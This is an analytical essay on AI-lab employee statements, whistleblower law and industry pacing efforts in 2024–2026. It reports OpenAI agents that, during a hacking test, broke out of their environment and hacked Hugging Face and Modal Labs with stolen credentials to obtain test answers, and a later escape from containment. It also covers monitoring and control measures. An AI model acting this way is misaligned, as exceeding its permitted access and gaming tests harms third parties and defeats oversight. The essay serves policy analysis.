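In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements with staff. American companies may not stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law to the SEC. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had required staff to give up government rewards for useful tips and to get its consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI has since removed the policy on exit agreements, but no public penalty seems to have followed.

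California went further with SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, and it requires the largest developers to give those employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The law therefore makes part of the letter's second request mandatory for labs that might never have agreed to it.

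The protection is narrow. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments restricted who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The risk must be large enough to cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and employees must report it to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company.

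Suppose a product engineer learns that an experimental agent could break into another company and do $50 million of damage. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her, because she doesn't work on safety testing and the damage is too small. An older California law might, since breaking into computers is a crime, but only if she told the government or someone at her own company. Neither law would protect her if she told METR or a newspaper.

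Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI applied the same reasoning to the three researchers fired by OpenAI. In a comment reprinted in Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), he wrote that disclosures to outside safety groups are "not protected by any law that I'm aware of" and probably shouldn't be. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues the opposite, that the law should protect a warning regardless of who receives it.

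Bullock has a point, because labs hold secrets that could help a careless rival catch up, and a right to share anything with any outside group would be easy to abuse. But a government office may have nobody who can judge a technical warning. The letter's second request could avoid this problem. If OpenAI had agreed in advance that staff could take any safety concern to METR, it would have had fewer grounds to dispute what Korbak was allowed to say.

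Almost a year after SB 53 took effect, nobody is publicly known to have used its whistleblower provisions. Kim lost his job before the law took effect. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face breach, relies on older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Employees may have made confidential reports, but the attorney general doesn't have to publish totals until 2027.

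New York already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In September 2026 its attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard across the United States. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. The 2024 signers had complained that existing protections did not cover such reports. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections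 their best chance of a vote.

Neither the bill nor the amendment had become law by early December 2026. Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reports that senators said in September that Congress's AI bills weren't moving. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its whistleblower provisions, lab employees in California would lose the only protection written specifically for them.

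European Union law comes closest to meeting the letter's fourth request. The EU's whistleblower directive can protect people who go public if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. The European Commission opened a tool for anonymous reports about AI in November 2025 and said that the directive's protection would extend to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. But the directive doesn't cover dangers that involve no breach of EU rules, and most researchers at the frontier labs work in the United States or Britain. No public case seems to have tested the new protection.

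The letter's influence on these laws is plausible but hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues quote it when explaining why Congress should act, and Grassley's bill addresses the letter's main legal complaint. However, California legislators had included whistleblower protections in an earlier bill, SB 1047, months before the letter appeared.

### Backing SB 1047 against employers' wishes

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. The state could have sued developers that failed to do so. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024.

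OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that Congress, not the states, should regulate such risks. Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported it.

On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to get biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for these dangers and guard against them. Their employers had been telling Newsom that the bill was unworkable or premature.

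Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, although smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not distinguish between risky and harmless uses. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies more on companies to disclose how they manage risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces its approach to an expert report on AI policy in California. Newsom had asked for expert advice when he announced the veto, so the employees may have helped keep AI legislation under discussion even though the bill they supported failed.

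How strongly a signature indicates sincere belief depends on who employed the signer. Employees of Anthropic or xAI who backed the bill were broadly agreeing with their company, while current employees of OpenAI, Google or Meta were contradicting their company's lobbyists before the governor had decided. Someone who wanted only to please managers would not have done that, so signatures from those three companies are better evidence of sincerity than most signatures on the 2023 statement. They also count against the view that such letters serve the signers' employers. Former employees had less to fear, unless they hoped to return or still held equity.

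The risk to the signers is easy to exaggerate. No lab is publicly known to have fired anyone for supporting SB 1047, and the signers didn't threaten to resign, unlike most of OpenAI's staff, who did so in November 2023 to get Altman reinstated. They were also a small minority at companies with thousands of employees. Their employers could ignore them, and OpenAI, Google and Meta continued to oppose the bill.

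OpenAI also opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, an attack that SB 53 didn't cover (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Employees had been asking for stronger rules for two years, but OpenAI had no urgent reason to want them until the breach.

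## The 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. A week later, employees of OpenAI and its main rivals published Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to help build ways to slow AI development in case that became necessary.

### The breach and Anthropic's June research

The breach began as a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI gave a collection of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and to a more capable research prototype. It had made both models less likely to refuse such tasks.

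The models found an unknown flaw in a program that stores copies of software packages, used it to reach a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, according to The Decoder. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems with stolen credentials and further exploits. They also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, Axios reported.

OpenAI said the models were only trying to solve the test. This is an example of the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had described ten years earlier. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to Nolan. That delay is probably the most worrying part for anyone who doubts that labs can oversee their models.

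On 4 June, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It also argued that the world lacked the tools to pace such acceleration deliberately, which the July signers later said in almost the same words.

The breach helps explain why the statement attracted so much attention, but the request has more to do with Anthropic's research. Better containment might have prevented the breach without slowing AI development. The signers were more concerned that AI would improve faster than people could learn to contain it.

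### The text, clause by clause

The signers first say that AI could make the future dramatically better but might not. They then write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". This is a claim about what the companies believe, which their employees are in a good position to know.

In comments on the statement, Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models did more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier and now only gave Claude instructions. At OpenAI, GPT-5.5 had helped speed up the computers it ran on by more than 20%, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

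The signers admit that it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress. In an invented example, a lab needs 12 months to build a model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The first four models take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, or about 29 months instead of the 48 they would take without any speedup. If each model cuts the time by only a tenth, the four take 41 months. Nobody knows which figure is more realistic, or how soon a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration, and Joseph wasn't sure "if or where it tops out".

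The signers write that society "may need the option to buy time" because of this uncertainty. They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist.

The request begins by citing "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Nolan reported that in the preceding two months the Trump administration had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The blogger thezvi thought the phrase was meant to persuade the White House that the request extended existing policy. But those controls applied to releases, and a lab could automate its research with a model it never released. When he signed, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI similarly warned that rules for public models alone might push the most advanced capabilities into private systems.

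The signers then ask the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They don't name any tools, but these might include ways to verify what labs report. thezvi mentions research showing that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough about how it ran them, so an inspector could rerun a sample of a lab's declared work and check that the results match.

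Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google both mentioned antitrust law, which can stop competitors from agreeing to slow down. Only the government could make an exception, which is a good reason to address the request to Washington.

The statement does not require any lab to slow down now, as *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out on the day of the launch.

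### Who signed and who didn't

The list of signatories grew slowly after the statement's release. It had 1,134 names at launch, 1,293 on the morning of 30 July (according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*) and 1,324 by 2 August. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who signed it, put the number at about 1,337 in his newsletter, which means about 85% of the signatories had signed before the release.

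Readers can look up the 867 people who gave names at launch but have to trust the organisers about the 267 who didn't. The list gives each anonymous signer's employer. The organisers knew who was behind at least one pseudonym. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name and that they had decided it was "cooler" to show his nickname.

Amodei was the only chief executive of a leading American lab on the launch list. Four of his co-founders signed too, as did OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. By 30 July, Shane Legg, who had signed the 2015 letter as a co-founder of DeepMind, had also signed.

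Altman and Hassabis were not on the launch list, although both had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Neither was hostile to the idea. On launch day, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Two weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would test models before release, with voluntary reviews that might later become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

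Nobody from xAI was on the launch list. Its owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed Hassabis's proposal, so he wasn't against all oversight. One possible reason for xAI's absence is that Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organise the statement, had publicly criticised xAI's safety record before the planned stock-market listing of xAI's parent company, SpaceX. Two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, founded Guidelight, according to *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s IPO*. An xAI engineer might reasonably have hesitated to sign a statement Guidelight had helped organise, or may never have received it.

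Andrew Trask's count from the evening of 28 July gives a rough idea of support at the three labs with the most signers.

| Employer | Signers | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers are the weakest part of the table. Some employees have no LinkedIn profile, and some people still list a former employer for months after leaving. Trask also counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count one person twice if the entry reads "Google DeepMind, Google". But these errors are unlikely to change the order of the top two. OpenAI's share would equal Anthropic's only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure.

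### When the employer agrees

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, "alongside other labs and the open-source community". Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their boss. The signers include recruiters and account executives as well as researchers, and some may have signed partly because their colleagues did. But any pressure to sign can't have been very strong, because about nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign.

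If signing was riskier at companies where management stayed silent, a larger share of signers there should have hidden their names. Google fits this prediction, since roughly a third of its signers are anonymous in the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, compared with about a fifth at Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta doesn't fit, because about a fifth of its signers were anonymous too, even though Zuckerberg was criticizing his rivals' pessimism that same day. People may also hide their names for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as avoiding online abuse.

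Writing some of the comments probably took more courage than signing. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe "much more likely". The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn had all signed by name, but many colleagues who kept their jobs had too, so signing probably had little to do with the firings.

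The companies' endorsements also committed them to little. OpenAI had signed an open letter in defence of open-weight models, dated four days before Pacing the Frontier. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft led the letter and 235 companies signed it. The two positions are consistent in principle but conflict in practice, because developers can't recall open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just reached roughly the level of the best American systems. A government that wanted to pace the frontier would have to decide what to do about such models. OpenAI could support both texts because neither required it to choose between them.

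Anthropic didn't sign the letter on open weights. It published its own position, in which it warned of misuse but denied ever wanting a ban.

### From an option to a slowdown

Seventy of the first 1,134 signers left comments, and they disagree about a great deal. The most reluctant barely support pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wasn't sure that automated AI research, the subject of the statement, was the right focus for the government.

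Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic took a middle position. He didn't think progress was dangerously fast yet, but expected that automated research might make it so within a couple of years.

Others already wanted to slow down. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, was afraid of every path that didn't include "a near-future negotiated slowdown". Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them.

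Signers meant different things by "slow down." Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted labs to put more of their effort into safety rather than slow their research. Signers also disagreed about power. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many proposals for a slowdown would leave AI in a few hands, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China.

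Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". That is clearly true of some signers, but Clyde and Bennett come close to wanting one. Only about 6% of signers left comments, and people with strong or unusual opinions were probably more likely to leave one, so the comments can't show which group was larger.

### Fifteen signatures or a thousand

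The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence was much more restrictive than the 2026 proposal. Developers would have had to wait for scientific agreement and public support before building superintelligence, whereas the 2026 proposal would let them continue until someone decided to use the new tools.

The Future of Life Institute counted 15 current employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the signers of the 2025 call. Pacing the Frontier launched with 1,054 signers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 70 times as many.

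The weaker demand surely explains part of this difference. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who opposes stopping, said the 2026 text was the first such letter he had found "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something the labs couldn't do alone. He presumably wouldn't have signed a call for a ban. Carroll, who can imagine wanting a ban, signed the milder text anyway. A mild statement can therefore attract both people who oppose a ban and people who might want one.

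But the two efforts differed in other ways. The 2025 call came from an outside group that has criticised the labs for years. In 2026, former insiders helped run the campaign, OpenAI helped with the wording, and the organisers gathered most of the names before publication. Nine months of rapid progress had also passed, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into two companies. If the institute had published its call again in the last week of July 2026, more lab employees might have signed it.

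A better test would show half of a lab's staff a request for pacing tools and the other half a call for a ban, on the same day and from the same organisers. Without such a test, the factor of 70 is best treated as an upper limit on the effect of the softer demand.

### Was the wording too vague?

thezvi, who defended the vague wording, singled out three choices that made the text easier to sign. The organisers separated preparing to intervene from intervening, used "pace" instead of "pause", and didn't spell out the danger of extinction. Someone who doubted that a slowdown was needed, or who didn't expect AI to kill everyone, could therefore still sign.

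Critics of the wording say it left the difficult questions open. Tim Fist, whom thezvi quotes approvingly, observed that the signers didn't specify what form an intervention would take or provide evidence that would convince lawmakers. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta who signed, wrote that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means. Soares complained that readers and signers could understand the same phrase differently. This happened almost at once, when ABC7 Los Angeles wrongly reported that the signers had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI.

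The signers of Pacing the Frontier agreed that automated research might outrun human control, that no company could deal with this alone, and that governments should prepare before a crisis. These claims are specific enough that someone who thinks governments should leave the speed of AI to the market, or that international coordination would only help China, couldn't honestly have signed the statement. The signers of the extinction statement three years earlier had not publicly agreed on that much.

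The statement's wording fails if anyone treats the signatures as votes for a particular policy. In early August, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the statement while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Surraco would probably have welcomed that interpretation, but Achiam, who had hoped any new powers would "not be expansive or excessive", might not have.

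## What labs and governments did after the 2026 statement

Between August and early December 2026, OpenAI halted some of its training twice, Anthropic opened its work to outside evaluators and delayed its next model, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Pacing the Frontier had asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, and the government took only small steps in that direction. The statement had not directly asked for any of the other measures.

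| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | Restraint; money and staff |
| 9 September | News breaks that Jacob Coxon has resigned from Anthropic | A personal sacrifice, not a change by the lab |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei proposes three steps and commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators | Talk; a rule for Anthropic |
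| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again | Restraint |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Written rules |
| 22 November | Jakub Pachocki publishes OpenAI's perplexity figures and proposes shared limits | Talk, with a disclosure useful to rivals |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes a law, delays a training run and sets a 14-day waiting period | Talk; a written rule; restraint |
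| 30 November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on superintelligence | Talk |
| 4 December | Jared Kaplan publishes Anthropic's figures in reply to Pachocki | Talk, with a similar disclosure |

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks for the newest models it planned to release. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had resumed some of the work, but its largest planned run was still on hold, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

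*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. The company began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. At that rate, chips that could complete 100 runs a month without monitoring could complete about 83 with it, assuming every part of a run needed monitoring. The computing power required grows as OpenAI trains more, whereas its 2023 promise to alignment research covered a fixed amount.

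ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) links the pause to the July breach, as Altman did. OpenAI had also noticed that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework, and it had promised to halt development at that level. The pause may therefore be a rare case of a lab holding back because of its own written rule. But OpenAI itself judged how dangerous the model was and when its safeguards were ready, and it had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

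刘 reported that some online commenters suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule out either explanation, but OpenAI had good commercial reasons to keep going. Its revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed and wanted it to catch up with Anthropic.

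OpenAI paused training in late September, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the pause to an escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. Both times, OpenAI stopped after its own systems had misbehaved, whereas a lab that paces itself would ideally slow down before that happens.

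### A resignation and a staff meeting

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, he thought Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible lab.

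A lab that trusts only itself will value winning the race more highly. If several labs think this way, even sincere concern about the danger makes them race harder.

Coxon gave up his job, which is better evidence of conviction than a signature. Several people who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported his post, including the safety lead Evan Hubinger.

On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had also discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival labs, at a recent staff meeting. OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Less training would have freed chips for paying customers, so safety may not have been the only reason a pause was attractive.

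### Amodei's three steps

The day after that report, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

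Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Only the first step bound Anthropic. Amodei said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they were safe, not halting training.

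He also said a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act very coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

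Under this argument, the value of a delay depends on how labs use it. A lab that spent a six-month pause designing a larger model would gain little safety. The evaluators are supposed to help by examining how a lab trains its models as well as the finished models.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Musk's reply is more surprising because nobody from his company, xAI, was on the July statement's launch list. But their replies did not commit them to letting evaluators in.

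Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might prefer a pace that preserved its lead. This objection is stronger against the second step than the first, because evaluators working inside Anthropic don't hold back its rivals.

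### Embedded evaluators

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic promised the evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the freedom to publish their findings without its editorial control. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison is only partly apt because Anthropic's promise was voluntary, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

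Such access could help with the assurance problem, because a rival that doubts Anthropic's word can read what the evaluators find. It may make OpenAI more confident that Anthropic is pacing, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI from it, so Amodei also asked governments to require other labs to grant the same access.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives an idea of how much outsiders may learn about a lab. It reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on the removed evidence.

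Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible aim for a company trying to slow a race, but the same cuts protect its trade secrets, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular cut served. They have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's judgement, and METR is free to disclose the cuts, so readers can learn how much they are missing.

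Anthropic also published figures about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power, and it gives a snapshot of all three at Anthropic. The company plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these, so a lab that wanted to present a flattering picture would have to convince more than one outside group.

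### The White House accord

President Trump took a more relaxed approach than Amodei, vowing on 29 September not to "stifle" the technology. That day he gathered technology executives at the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

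OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". These cover internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Altman later wrote that the labs had also agreed under the accord to establish safety standards and best practices.

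Companies face no penalty for ignoring these promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and the accord's text refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters it was "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests he saw little need for more.

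The accord included companies whose chief executives had not signed the July statement, such as Meta and xAI, which makes it more useful for coordination. But as with the White House commitments of 2023, the companies probably joined more because the president asked them to than because of any statement.

The accord also did little to meet the signers' request. It covers only American companies, and its audits and board oversight mainly concern safety practices, not the speed of AI research. The government came closer to the request in its dealings with China. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't limit progress, but the two governments would begin to share the kind of information that pacing would require.

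### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between labs "are legally challenging" and would need government support. The main difficulty is antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing to compete less. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when rivals agree to limit output.

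If Northlake and Corvid, the invented labs from earlier, agree not to release stronger models before June, their customers have to wait. Each company can also keep charging full price for an older model without fear of being overtaken. These effects are the same whether the labs are worried about safety or profits.

Good intentions are an unreliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors may not decide that competition itself is harmful.

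Antitrust law leaves labs much freer to act alone than together. If Northlake announces that it will wait, and Corvid independently decides to wait as well, they have made no agreement. But without a promise, each may fear that the other will stop waiting, and labs risk breaking antitrust law if they exchange the assurances that would make restraint rational. They can more safely work together on testing methods, as long as they don't use those meetings to settle release dates.

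Congress could write an antitrust exemption for agreements about safety. The White House accord doesn't provide one, since a president can't change a statute alone. But the largest labs could use a broad exemption to divide the market or keep prices high.

### A limit measured by perplexity

Any agreement on pacing would also need a way to measure progress. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

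In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the model's loss on that prediction is −ln *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The average loss over a text is the log-perplexity, and *e* raised to that average is the perplexity.

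Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Its losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, which average 0.80. The perplexity is

*e*^0.80 ≈ 2.2,

so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower perplexity on the same passage.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly as models get better at this kind of prediction. He expects further "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2. He wants developers to commit to not crossing common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's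 method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

The proposal is more exact than the Asilomar principle that called for "strict" controls on self-improving systems, because an inspector with access to the model could check a limit of 0.70. It may also be better than a limit on computing power alone. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, noted that much of the acceleration may come from using computing power more efficiently, which such a limit would miss.

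Labs split text into tokens differently, so their models' perplexity scores aren't directly comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in four. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better.

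A uniform limit per token would therefore stop Anthropic sooner. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. Measuring the loss per character would remove most of the problem. But Davidmanheim thought a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only the results of pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so most of the improvement must have come from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that improvement. It also would not have required OpenAI's August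 pause, which affected only reinforcement learning.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that a lab could also cheat, easily raising a model's perplexity without much harming the abilities that matter. He would rather cap computing power or require a delay before labs use new models. Davidmanheim thought most other measures would be easier to game, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone was not enough.

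### Anthropic's reply

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Although the disclosure was meant to help labs slow down, it may also encourage rivals to speed up by spending more on pretraining, since the figures show that pretraining still yields gains. Raschka (2026) drew that conclusion from them in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

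On 30 November thezvi called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why perplexity was a poor measure. Anthropic did both four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, shared the company's curve and called OpenAI's article a valuable contribution. He offered to work on shared measures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

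If he is right about reinforcement learning, the limit might make AI harder to control. A lab that couldn't improve its pretraining would put more effort into teaching models through rewards, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a good score on a test. A workable rule would have to cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

This exchange is the best evidence so far for the view that public commitments help rivals coordinate. Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay when he wrote of the need for shared safety measures, and Kaplan responded to a disclosure with one of his own. Each company gave up a little secrecy after the other had taken a visible step. But by 5 December they had only exchanged measurements, which is much easier than stopping a training run, and had not agreed on a limit.

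### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published new proposals on the same day. Amodei suggested a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

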